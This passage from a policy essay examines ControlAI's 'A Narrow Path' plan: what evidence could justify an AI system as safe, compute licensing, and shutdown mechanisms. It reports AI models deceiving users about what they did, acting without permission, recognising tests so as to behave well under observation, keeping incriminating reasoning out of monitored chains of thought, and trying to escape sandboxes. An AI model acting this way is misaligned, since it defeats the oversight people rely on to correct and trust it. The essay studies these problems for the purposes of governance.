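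Users also don't pick their requests at random. Some look for failures, and once one person publishes a request that causes one, thousands can repeat it. Testers can partly compensate by making their tests much harder than ordinary use. If a system withstands 10,000 determined attacks, its failure rate in everyday use is probably far below 3 in 10,000. But that conclusion relies on the testers' judgement of how hard their attacks were, which the formula doesn't measure.

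### Evidence about what a model tends to do

Much of the evidence that OpenAI published with Astra concerns its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could do something else. In a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task.

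These results are good reasons to prefer Astra to Sol. They are less useful to a regulator applying ControlAI's rule, who needs to know how often Astra misbehaves rather than whether it misbehaves less than Sol, which may itself have been unacceptable.

Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. One clear deception refutes the claim that a model never deceives its users, while thousands of honest answers only lower the upper bound on how often it might. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the interview at length. According to the interview, the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without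 asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer a good result, which makes the bad one more believable.

GPT-6.1 Astra came less than a month after its predecessor and behaved worse on these measures, so the evidence for one version can't carry over to the next. A company would have to gather evidence again for every model it wants to deploy.

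A further problem with tests of disposition is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The model may behave well for that reason, and the result is then weak evidence of how it behaves when unobserved. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one of OpenAI's training runs. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that miclchen wrote with an AI model's help, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the same trend.

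Testers can discard the tests a model recognised only if they know which ones those were. At a recognition rate of 20.6%, discarding them would reduce 10,000 clean tests to 7,940 and raise the bound only from 0.030% to 0.038%. But testers mostly rely on the model's written reasoning to identify these tests, and the model may not mention its suspicion there. The recognised tests are also unlikely to be a random sample. A staged opportunity to do something terrible probably looks more artificial than a routine programming task, so testers may lose evidence about the dangerous behaviour that most concerns a regulator.

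Current models work through a problem in text, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second system can monitor that text for signs of bad intentions, such as a statement that the model is going to cheat. Researchers call the reliability of this monitoring "monitorability". Monitoring could strengthen a safety justification considerably, because the chain of thought gives a reason for the model's behaviour as well as a record of it.

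OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* noted. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI added that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that the risk may mostly affect tasks that need little reasoning. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

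According to OpenAI's evidence, Astra behaves better than Sol but is harder to check. Most customers would accept that trade-off. But ControlAI's rule requires a company to justify its system, so a safer model with weaker evidence could fail even if a more dangerous model that is easier to check passed. The rule is meant to allow this seemingly perverse result, because the claim that Astra behaves better rests partly on tests that are harder to trust when a model is harder to monitor.

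The trend may continue. Astra uses an architecture called a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

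The companies themselves do not claim that evidence about dispositions is enough. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that during research it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog bases its argument on the claims that existing techniques can, at least in ideal circumstances, adequately align early AGI systems, but that researchers are unlikely to understand the risk of misalignment well enough in the short term to predict it reliably. If both claims are right, a company could build a safe model but be unable to show that it is safe, and *A Narrow Path* would ban it.

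### Reading the network

Interpretability would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers record the activity inside a network as it processes text and look for patterns that accompany a particular idea, such as a poison or an intention to mislead. They can strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes as they expect. A model may behave differently in tests than in real use, but its parameters are the same in both, so a complete account of them would cover untested situations.

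Researchers have no complete account of any large model. Partial accounts, like tests, can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. If researchers find that a network represents the steps for making a nerve agent, they know it holds dangerous knowledge, but if they find nothing, the knowledge may be absent or their method may have missed it.

*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that AI would probably need effective interpretability to match the standards of less dangerous industries, and that the techniques don't yet exist. Until they do, it recommends treating AI like an unfamiliar virus. When researchers don't know how lethal or contagious a virus is, they study it by default in a laboratory of the highest safety level.

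The OECD article's comparison with virus research supports a slightly different policy from ControlAI's. Scientists can study a virus they don't yet understand, provided they do so in a suitably secure laboratory. The equivalent for AI would be to let developers study an unexplained model in an isolated data centre. The article goes further than its analogy, however, and proposes halting further development until models meet basic risk-management requirements. ControlAI also has a reason to be strict, since an AI model, unlike a virus, might look for weaknesses in its containment.

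Of Miotti's examples, only interpretability could support a safety justification for a general model without removing part of the model's knowledge. OpenAI also concluded from its monitorability results that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Proof relative to a model of the world

The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof, which a research programme called "guaranteed safe AI" aims to provide. The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, if the world model is accurate, the system will meet the specification, or that its probability of failing to do so will not exceed a stated limit.

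For example, suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical reactor that must never reach 200°C. According to the world model, the temperature rises by at most 5°C a minute while the heater is on and falls while it is off. The designers add a gatekeeper that reads the temperature every minute and keeps the heater off for the next minute if the reading is above 190°C. If the reading is 190°C or lower, the reactor can't get hotter than 195°C before the next reading, and if it is above 190°C, the reactor cools. A reactor that starts below 190°C therefore never gets hotter than 195°C.

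This proof makes no assumptions about the AI, so it would hold even for a network that nobody understands or one optimized to overheat the reactor. It also covers an unlimited number of uses, which no amount of testing could do.

But the proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model omits a fault that lets the reaction heat up with the heater off, the reactor can explode even if the mathematics is correct. The specification can also leave something out. If it sets no limit on pressure, the reactor could stay below 195°C and still burst.

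The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach. Its *Safeguarded AI* (2024) describes a gatekeeper AI designed to understand the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. People would build the gatekeeper together with frontier AI. By the end of the programme, ARIA hopes to demonstrate, in at least one narrow domain, a system that outperforms existing operations and is more robust.

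If an untrusted AI builds the safeguards, people don't have to trust it to accept its proof. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but a short program can check one mechanically, however clever or dishonest the prover was. The world model has no equivalent check, so people have to compare it with reality. A model complicated enough to describe an economy or a human body could contain errors that no reviewer would notice.

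For this reason, the method suits machines with a well-understood job much better than it suits chatbots. To prove that a language model will never help anyone make a biological weapon, its developer would need a mathematical definition of "help" and a model of what people do with the answers, since the same paragraph about growing bacteria may help a student pass an exam or a terrorist commit murder.

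A less strict approach than formal proof could cover more cases. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that has no goals of its own and only makes predictions, as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate whether an agent's proposed action could plausibly cause harm, without needing a formal specification of every bad outcome. Because these estimates would not be proofs, a regulator would need evidence that they are accurate, and most of that evidence would again come from tests.

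Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, thinks the whole search will fail. He argues that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "safer AI", which isn't good enough when human existence is at stake. If he is right, a rule that demanded complete certainty would permanently ban advanced general systems. His conclusion doesn't affect the reactor, because the proof there concerns a heater and the AI remains uncontrolled. It also matters less under Miotti's standard, which accepts a very confident estimate, though Yampolskiy would presumably reply that no such estimate can justify risking extinction.

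Some proposals demand proof. Keep the Future Human would let an international agency raise its limits on computation only with provable safety guarantees. This standard is much clearer than "robust arguments", and given current knowledge it would keep the limits where they are for a long time.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has adopted part of ControlAI's approach. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new levels of capability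 bring new complexity.

The guidelines cover how a company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that under them, developers would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Developers would also track how often models recognise tests, and stop if the rate passed a set threshold. Automated graders would not see a model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to make it look good.

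OpenAI also addressed who judges the argument. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, someone outside the training team must look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and present both in a written dissent. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if somebody discovers a problem that may invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

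A written dissent is a good idea that ControlAI's regulator could copy. A Narrow Path is strict about who bears the burden of proof but has no similar procedure for finding mistakes in a persuasive document. The vetoes are less reassuring, because everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check the documents, but A Narrow Path would have an outside body make the decision.

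OpenAI's safety cases also support a narrower claim than ControlAI's, that a training run won't cause harm while it is under way. The Indian Express notes that they don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI can rely on containment to support the narrower claim. In its November post, it said that it had introduced safety cases and that frontier training should take place with no live internet access. It also tests the training sandbox by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, so the attackers are about as capable as the models being contained.

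OpenAI uses several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. It says the Hugging Face incident showed why nobody should rely on the sandbox alone. If three layers each failed independently once in 100 attempts, all three would fail together once in a million. But the failures may have a common cause. A model that recognises its tests and reveals little in its chain of thought could pass an alignment evaluation and escape a monitor's notice for related reasons. Anyone who multiplies the layers' failure rates in a safety case has to show that the layers fail independently.

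thezvi wasn't sure that full implementation of the guidelines would be enough but thought it would be far better than present practice. That seems fair. Since then, OpenAI has proposed that all laboratories show adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds before making more capable systems, starting with a check on monitorability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the proposal leaves open both where the threshold should be and how a laboratory would pass. ControlAI's "robust arguments" have the same weakness.

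### Which evidence would be enough

A system with few possible outputs and no outside connections would satisfy the plan however it is interpreted. A machine controller like the one in the reactor would too, if engineers had tested the world model thoroughly. Developers can produce both kinds of evidence today.

It is less clear whether an isolated training run could be justified. The plan's supporters want a justification before a company runs a system, and a company could offer one by arguing that the system is contained, without claiming anything about what the model has learned. If a regulator accepted this argument, companies could keep studying models they can't explain, whereas requiring an argument about the model itself would stop most frontier training.

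No available evidence comes close to showing that a model like Astra is safe to release publicly. OpenAI can't argue that Astra is unable to hack. Its tests of Astra's disposition support a claim that failures are rare, but the upper bound on the failure rate is too high for the worst harms, and Astra recognised an unknown share of the tests as tests. Interpretability isn't ready to supply the missing evidence, and nobody can write the specification that a proof of safety would need. Miotti's standard, a very confident estimate, is less strict than certainty, but it would still exclude Astra for any capability where a single failure could be catastrophic.

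A regulator could try to avoid this problem by allowing a model to be released in stages. After 10,000 clean tests, it might permit 100,000 closely monitored uses, with at most about 30 failures expected under the bound. If all of those went well, it could permit a million uses, and the expected number of failures would again be at most about 30, because the bound on the failure rate falls as fast as the number of uses grows. Each stage would also replace some of the artificial tests with real use. This approach is reasonable for a product if people could survive 30 of its failures, but it doesn't work if a failure could mean help with a pandemic weapon or an escape that nobody can reverse.

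## The three licences, followed through one application

ControlAI proposes that a national regulator control AI development mainly through three licences. Developers would need a training licence for any training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Cloud companies and data centres operating above 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would need a compute licence. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence. The figures come from the 2025 brief and also appear in ControlAI's British and American versions.

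US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed a licensing regime for advanced models. As Lawfare explained, licensing lets a government set rules for how developers train a model, rather than waiting until its release.

### A developer applies

Suppose Tern, an invented company, wants to train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb, so this run would need about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is 50 times the threshold, so Tern needs a training licence.

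Tern has to give the regulator a detailed plan for reducing the risks, including procedures for shutting the model down if the risks prove unacceptable. ControlAI wants these plans to match the promises that AI companies made at the Seoul AI Summit in 2024, which would turn a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. The American brief doesn't mention Seoul here and would require Tern to explain how it will manage the risks of the model's "intended use". A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so Tern could describe only some typical uses.

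The ban on unbounded systems applies to licensed models too, so Tern also has to justify the model's safety. ControlAI's American brief states this rule backwards, presumably by accident. It says nobody should develop or deploy a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, would permit only systems that nobody can show to be safe.

Neither brief sets a deadline for the regulator's decision or specifies whether a licence covers one training run or several. This matters to Tern because it has to arrange its computers long before training starts. To finish in 100 days, it needs a sustained speed of 5.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that in practice, Tern needs about 145,000 of them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance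 State*, a blog essay defending a different plan, gives a price of $40,000 per chip, which brings the cost of the chips alone to $5.8 billion. A company that has spent that much will press hard for quick approval.

### What the data-centre threshold means

The data centre where Tern trains its model needs a compute licence because it runs at hundreds of times the threshold. The operator has to track its hardware and follow "know your customer" rules, which means checking customers' identities as a bank does. The regulator could use these records to check Tern's application. A customer that uses 5.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s for 100 days has performed 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, even if its application gives a different figure.

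The two thresholds fit together. A data centre running at exactly 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would need

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about 3.2 years,

to finish a run that requires a training licence. Tern's run would take it 158 years. The regulator can therefore leave smaller data centres alone without much risk that one of them will quickly train a large model in secret.

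The compute threshold is low, though. At the H100's rated speed, 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s takes about 100 chips, which cost about $4 million. Many universities and medium-sized companies could own that many, and they would need a compute licence even if they used the chips to model the weather. The brief also doesn't specify whether the threshold refers to the rated speed or the speed the chips achieve in practice. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the 3.2 years would become about eight.

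A Narrow Path would also cap the total computing power of each data centre, which the brief would not. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the cap would be "a pretty high limit". He took the idea from nuclear arms control, where "breakout time" means how long a country would need to build a bomb if it stopped obeying the rules. With a cap on every data centre, someone training an illegally large model would need years to finish unless they first smuggled in more chips.

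How much warning the cap gives depends on how much larger the illegal run is than the legal ones. If the regulator wants a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to take two years, it has to cap data centres at about 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. Tern's licensed run, half that size, would then take a year. If the cap instead lets companies finish their legal runs in three months, someone could finish a run twice as large in six months, while a run ten times as large would take two and a half years.

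### A firm builds on the model

Sorrel, an invented software firm, wants to use Tern's model to answer questions from an insurance company's customers. Sorrel needs an application licence, and under the American brief it must declare the purpose and the sector. ControlAI included this requirement because some members of Congress would rather regulate AI sector by sector. A company might then develop a dangerous general-purpose model but seek approval for only one narrow, harmless-looking use.

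Sorrel's licence would probably be automatic. The general brief grants automatic approval to any application with no significant upgrade in capability. The American brief also requires the application to be substantially similar to one that already has a licence, so the first firm to offer an insurance assistant would have to wait for a review, while later firms with similar products would not. Either way, the American brief would require Sorrel to obtain any approval that insurance regulators demand.

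The scheme needs automatic approval, because otherwise the regulator would have to review every small business and hobbyist who builds something on a licensed model. But much then depends on the word "significant", which neither brief defines.

Suppose that Sorrel then trains the model further on 100 million tokens of chemistry papers and gives it access to a laboratory's ordering system. By the same rule of thumb, the extra training takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/400,000 of what Tern used, but it could make the model much more useful to someone who wants to make a poison. Adding the ordering system required no training, but the software around a model can also matter a lot, as the two scores of GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games showed. The regulator would therefore have to test the finished application to learn whether Sorrel had upgraded it.

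*Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* acknowledges that such later changes can add a lot of capability, but recommends that regulators count only the compute used in the main training run, because the known scaling laws describe that stage and counting the rest would be impractical. The application licence therefore matters more, since it is the only one of the three that would cover what people do to a model after that run.

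However, it covers only licensed models. *Beyond the Threshold* notes that a developer can take a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and, at a tiny fraction of the original cost, adapt it to show advanced and potentially harmful behaviour in a particular field. That is a tenth of the training compute at which a training licence is required. If Sorrel adapted such a model instead of Tern's, it would need no application licence, and if it rented only a few chips, its supplier might not need a compute licence either. ControlAI's general prohibitions would still apply to Sorrel, but nobody would check beforehand whether it obeyed them.

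### The regulator and its penalties

ControlAI suggests turning the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up into independent regulators. In the United States, a panel of commissioners with staggered terms would lead the agency, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The President would nominate the commissioners, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. ControlAI would prefer to move the agency out of the Department of Commerce, but accepts that Congress might leave it there or put it in another department. It advises against placing the agency in the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency, because legal restrictions would make it hard for them to deal with American companies.

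A separate body, the AI Safety Board, would set the thresholds with advice from a group of scientists. The American brief calls it the AI Security Board and doesn't specify whether the commissioners could overrule it.

The American agency could charge fees to the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does. ControlAI expects this to produce prompt decisions. But the FDA collects fees from a large industry, while only a handful of companies train the largest AI models. If one of them supplied a fifth of the agency's budget, the agency could lose money by refusing its next application. Congress could reduce this pressure to approve applications by setting fees that don't depend on how many licences a company obtains.

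Under the general brief, a company that breaks any of the prohibitions can lose its licences and AI systems and face prosecution. A Narrow Path lists harsher penalties, according to a participant in a June 2025 research sprint that Apart Research held to look for weaknesses in the plan. The regulator could stop training runs or whole projects, permanently revoke licences, have teams dismissed and individuals prosecuted, and in extreme cases dissolve a company and auction its assets.

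The brief attaches its penalties to the prohibitions, such as the ban on superintelligence, and gives none for training a model without a licence. The threat of losing a licence wouldn't deter Tern if it had never had one, and the brief doesn't specify what would happen to the company if it didn't apply and its model turned out to be harmless.

Deleting Tern's model would also end every product built on it, including Sorrel's. If hospitals and banks were among the users, the regulator might hesitate to give the order. It could require businesses that provide essential services to keep a second system ready, but the brief doesn't mention this.

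The same participant doubted that an independent regulator was realistic in China, where the central government, local officials and regulated companies put pressure on agencies. The participant suggested relying instead on technical competence and outside verification, as China's civil nuclear industry does with international inspectors. The American proposal has a milder version of this problem, because the President would choose the chairman and the President's party could hold a majority of the seats.

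### How better training methods erode a fixed threshold

The training licence depends on a link between computation and capability that changes as researchers find better methods. If the methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP achieves what once required

10<sup>25</sup> × *g*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP.

Nobody knows the exact rate, and it may not be steady. For two assumed rates, the table shows how large a run with the original methods would have to be to match an unlicensed run just under the threshold.

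| Years after the threshold was set | 3 times more efficient each year | 6 times more efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

At the slower rate, an unlicensed developer could match a model that had needed 9 times the threshold after two years, and Tern's model after about 3.6 years. At the faster rate, it could match a model that had needed 36 times the threshold after two years, and Tern's after about 2.2. Tern would have gone through the whole licensing process for a model that anyone with enough chips could soon train without a licence.

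The data-centre threshold weakens in the same way. A data centre running at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would at first need 3.2 years to train a model at the licensing threshold. Two years later, it could train an equally capable one in 129 days at the slower rate, or in 32 days at the faster one.

The Board could keep lowering the training threshold to compensate. After two years it would have to be about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the slower rate and 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> at the faster one. This would work for a while, though each reduction would bring in smaller companies and more university laboratories. It can't work for the plan's full 20 years unless progress slows. At a steady threefold annual improvement, the threshold would fall to about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, an amount of computation that a single H100 could do in about three seconds.

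Progress would probably slow somewhat, because researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a method works at scale, and the plan would restrict those. The ban on AI systems that improve AI systems would also remove a tool that companies increasingly use to find better methods. But even on optimistic assumptions, a threshold that becomes much less useful within a few years needs frequent revision.

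Legal writers have reached a similar view. *Beyond FLOPs (2026)* warns that definitions based on training computation may not be sustainable as training becomes more efficient. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agrees that regulators will need to update these thresholds, but sees no reason to do without them. It observes in its *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that risk rarely changes suddenly at a particular number in any field, and governments set thresholds anyway.

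The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating companies instead of models, for example once a company's annual spending on AI research or computing power passes a certain amount. Tern's $5.8 billion of chips would bring it under the rules, and a more efficient training method wouldn't exempt it as long as it kept spending. This is a clear improvement for regulating the largest companies, but it would miss a small company that uses the new methods to train a dangerous model cheaply, which is the case that makes erosion worrying.

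Miotti would add a test of ability, in which the regulator would give an AI system the same tasks as remote workers. If the system outperformed them, the law would treat it as though it had crossed the computation threshold. Docker wondered whether regulators could simply collect data from websites where companies hire freelancers, but Miotti thought governments should develop a formal benchmark. He also said the test would cover systems that reach high ability through extra computation while answering.

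This test is the best reply to the objection that monitoring data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms, because it doesn't depend on how the developer achieved the result. However, it comes too late for a training licence to prevent the training. Tern knows before it starts that its run will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but a small company can't know that its model will outperform remote workers until the model exists. The regulator could still forbid the company to release the model or train it further, so the test would be more useful if companies had to apply it several times during training.

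### Splitting a run to avoid a licence

Tern might also try to stay below the thresholds by dividing the work. Docker raised the case of a company that spreads one training run over 100 data centres to conceal it. If each ran just below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, none would need a compute licence, but together they would reach almost 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. If splitting the run didn't slow it down, they could do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 12 days.

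Spreading a training run over the internet would make it much slower, because the chips constantly exchange corrections to the parameters, and these take much longer to send over the internet than across a building. Miotti relied on this inefficiency, and on inspections and sanctions for anyone who tried it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. If "leading" means a model of Tern's size, that is 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a twentieth of the licensing threshold.

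But the loss of speed would have to be enormous to make the scheme safe. Even if the 100 data centres worked at a tenth of their combined speed, they would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about four months. The better protection is that Tern would need about 10,000 H100s, worth $400 million, and the regulator could notice the purchase. Gideon Daniel Giftson T's proposal in the Apart sprint, to start oversight where the chips are made, would help because the compute licence alone tracks only hardware whose owner has already declared it or come to the regulator's attention.

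A developer could also split the model instead of the hardware. In a scenario from the same sprint, a laboratory trains several models, each just below the threshold, and merges them into a more capable one after passing an audit. Tern could divide its computation among 60 such models. The merged model would almost certainly be weaker than one trained in a single run of the same total size, but nothing in the 2025 brief requires the regulator to count their combined computation.

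Keep the Future Human offers a rule that would count the training of all 60 models. Under this rule, the regulator counts every calculation whose result could have changed an AI system's answer. That also includes any later fine-tuning, preparing the data and producing the answer itself. An earlier calculation counts unless someone can show that it was irrelevant.

This method is much harder to evade than counting only the main training run, but it is also much more work. If Tern used an older model to write part of its training text, some of that model's training would also belong in the total, and Tern might not have the records. A regulator could sensibly use the simple count to decide who has to apply for a licence, and the full count when it suspects a company has split up its work.

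### Whether licensing is feasible, and whom it favours

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing AI is infeasible and would concentrate power.

Miotti argues that licensing is feasible because training depends on physical infrastructure. A program is easy to hide, but a large data centre is an expensive building that uses a lot of electricity and is full of machines that only a few suppliers make. This is convincing for a run like Tern's. For models near the threshold, the arithmetic supports Narayanan and Kapoor, and more so each year, because the regulator has to supervise either ever smaller clusters or ever more capable models that need no licence. Licensing can feasibly control the largest companies for several years, but the case that it can control everyone for 20 years is weak.

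The worry about power has some merit because the companies themselves once welcomed licensing. OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An application that requires lawyers, safety researchers and months of waiting costs a large company a small share of its budget, but could put a new competitor out of business. If the regulator then stopped issuing licences for more capable models, existing licence holders could sell the best permitted AI without fear of being overtaken.

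ControlAI can reply that its plan would restrict the largest companies most, because they want to build superintelligence and the plan forbids it. Small companies need no training licence if they train below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and most of those that build on licensed models get automatic approval. This answers the charge that licensing is meant to protect the leading companies. But licensing could still protect them in practice, because they can gain from a rule that keeps competitors out of their market even if they are barred from building superintelligence.

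Giftson also found the licensing framework inequitable, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki. The summary doesn't specify who is at a disadvantage, but smaller operators probably are, because of the cost of applying and the low compute threshold. A university with 150 H100s needs the same kind of licence as a cloud company with a million, and has far fewer staff to handle the application. Simpler rules for smaller data centres and fees that rise with size would help.

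His complaint about vague definitions also applies to the licences. The regulator can work with the FLOP thresholds once it decides how to count FLOPs. "Significant capability upgrades" and "substantially similar" are much vaguer, and they determine which of possibly thousands of firms get automatic approval. ControlAI's brief is only three pages long and leaves such details to the Board, as many laws leave them to an agency. The Board would have to publish examples soon after starting work, because Sorrel can't declare an upgrade if it doesn't know what counts as one.

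### Limits in American law

An American president couldn't create this system alone. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly require new legislation, though the government might achieve some of the same goals with its existing powers over industrial production and exports. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives one reason, the "major questions doctrine", under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise an agency before the agency decides matters of great economic or political importance.

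Tern might then argue that the licence violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent that Mark and Scher discuss is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s and challenged the requirement to get a government licence before publishing it. A district court agreed that his program was speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and it doesn't bind other courts.

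From this, Mark and Scher infer that the Constitution probably protects Tern's training algorithms, which its engineers write, read and discuss, but not the trillions of parameters that training produces. Nobody uses a list of parameters to communicate an idea. Mark and Scher expect that courts would accept a licensing system even if some of the software counts as speech, provided the system has proper procedures for companies to challenge decisions.

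Courts would be much stricter about a government ban on publishing AI research, allowing it only if publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. ControlAI's three licences mostly avoid this problem because they cover training, hardware and products. But this means better training methods can still spread, which makes the thresholds less effective.

Companies also have a right to fair procedure before the government takes away something they are entitled to. Mark and Scher think this poses little danger to a licensing law, but they advise regulators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If Tern gains a right to its model when it receives the training licence, the regulator will find it harder to refuse permission for release. If the right begins only with the release, Tern has to spend its billions with no assurance that it can sell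 anything.

Mark and Scher think slow procedure is the largest obstacle. American agencies normally have to propose a rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, and opponents can then sue. At the rates in the table, a new threshold that takes two years to adopt will be out of date by a factor of 9 or 36. Congress could avoid much of this delay by writing a schedule of falling thresholds into the law and letting the Board depart from it when the evidence changes.

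### Who should hold the off switch

Giftson's last complaint was that the plan prepares too little for "black-swan" events, rare disasters that nobody foresaw. The scheme's main provision for them is the Board's power to order a shutdown.

A commenter on the forum post by Miotti and colleagues quoted a sentence, apparently from the plan, that would let the authorities order the model's developer, or the company that supplies its computing power, to shut the model down in an emergency. The commenter worried that these companies would hesitate because a shutdown would be so expensive for them, and so suggested giving the regulator the shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

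That would solve the problem of hesitation, since the regulator loses no customers when Tern's model stops, but it would create other problems. A switch that can stop every licensed model in the country is an attractive target for hackers and for a government that wants to silence a company. The threat of damages could also make the regulator hesitate. If an hour without Tern's model costs its customers $10 million, an official who isn't sure the danger is real may wait for more evidence.

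The reader later concluded that the plan probably intended something similar, using controls built into the chips, and that company shutdowns were meant to last only until such chips became common. Miotti described chips that could check whether the company still had a valid licence and whether anyone had authorised the training run. In 2024 these chips were only prototypes.

Keep the Future Human describes how such a chip could work as a meter. The regulator permits a certain amount of computation, and when the model has used it up, the chips stop until they receive a new permission. To shut a model down, the regulator only has to withhold the next permission. Tern might receive its 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 portions, each lasting about a day, and the regulator could ask for test results before releasing more.

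With an ordinary switch, a dangerous model keeps running until somebody notices the danger and acts, and OpenAI took days to notice anything during the attack on Hugging Face. A meter stops the model unless somebody decides that it may continue, which suits a plan that puts the burden of proof on the developer. But if the regulator renewed permission automatically instead of looking at the evidence each time, as it probably would for a model that millions of people use every hour, the meter would protect no better than the switch.

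The meter also has to be reliable, because a fault in the regulator's computers could stop every licensed model at once, including those that hospitals use. The regulator could issue longer permissions for models in public use and shorter ones for training runs, where a day's interruption costs money but harms nobody. Neither device can stop a copy running on ordinary chips without the meter. If Tern published its parameters, or someone stole them, the regulator could stop Tern's servers, but the copies would keep running.

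## The later phases: international bodies and a predictive science of AI

A national licence binds only the developers in the country that issues it. If one government caps its laboratories and another doesn't, researchers and money can move to the second country, and the first government will face pressure to drop its cap. ControlAI designed Phase 1 of A Narrow Path to prevent this.

### The bodies of Phase 1

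A treaty would commit its members to the limits of Phase 0 and set up an International AI Safety Commission. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Miotti compared the Commission to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations into weapons. The Commission would track large stocks of computing power and check that each member licenses its developers and enforces the bans. Members would also monitor one another.

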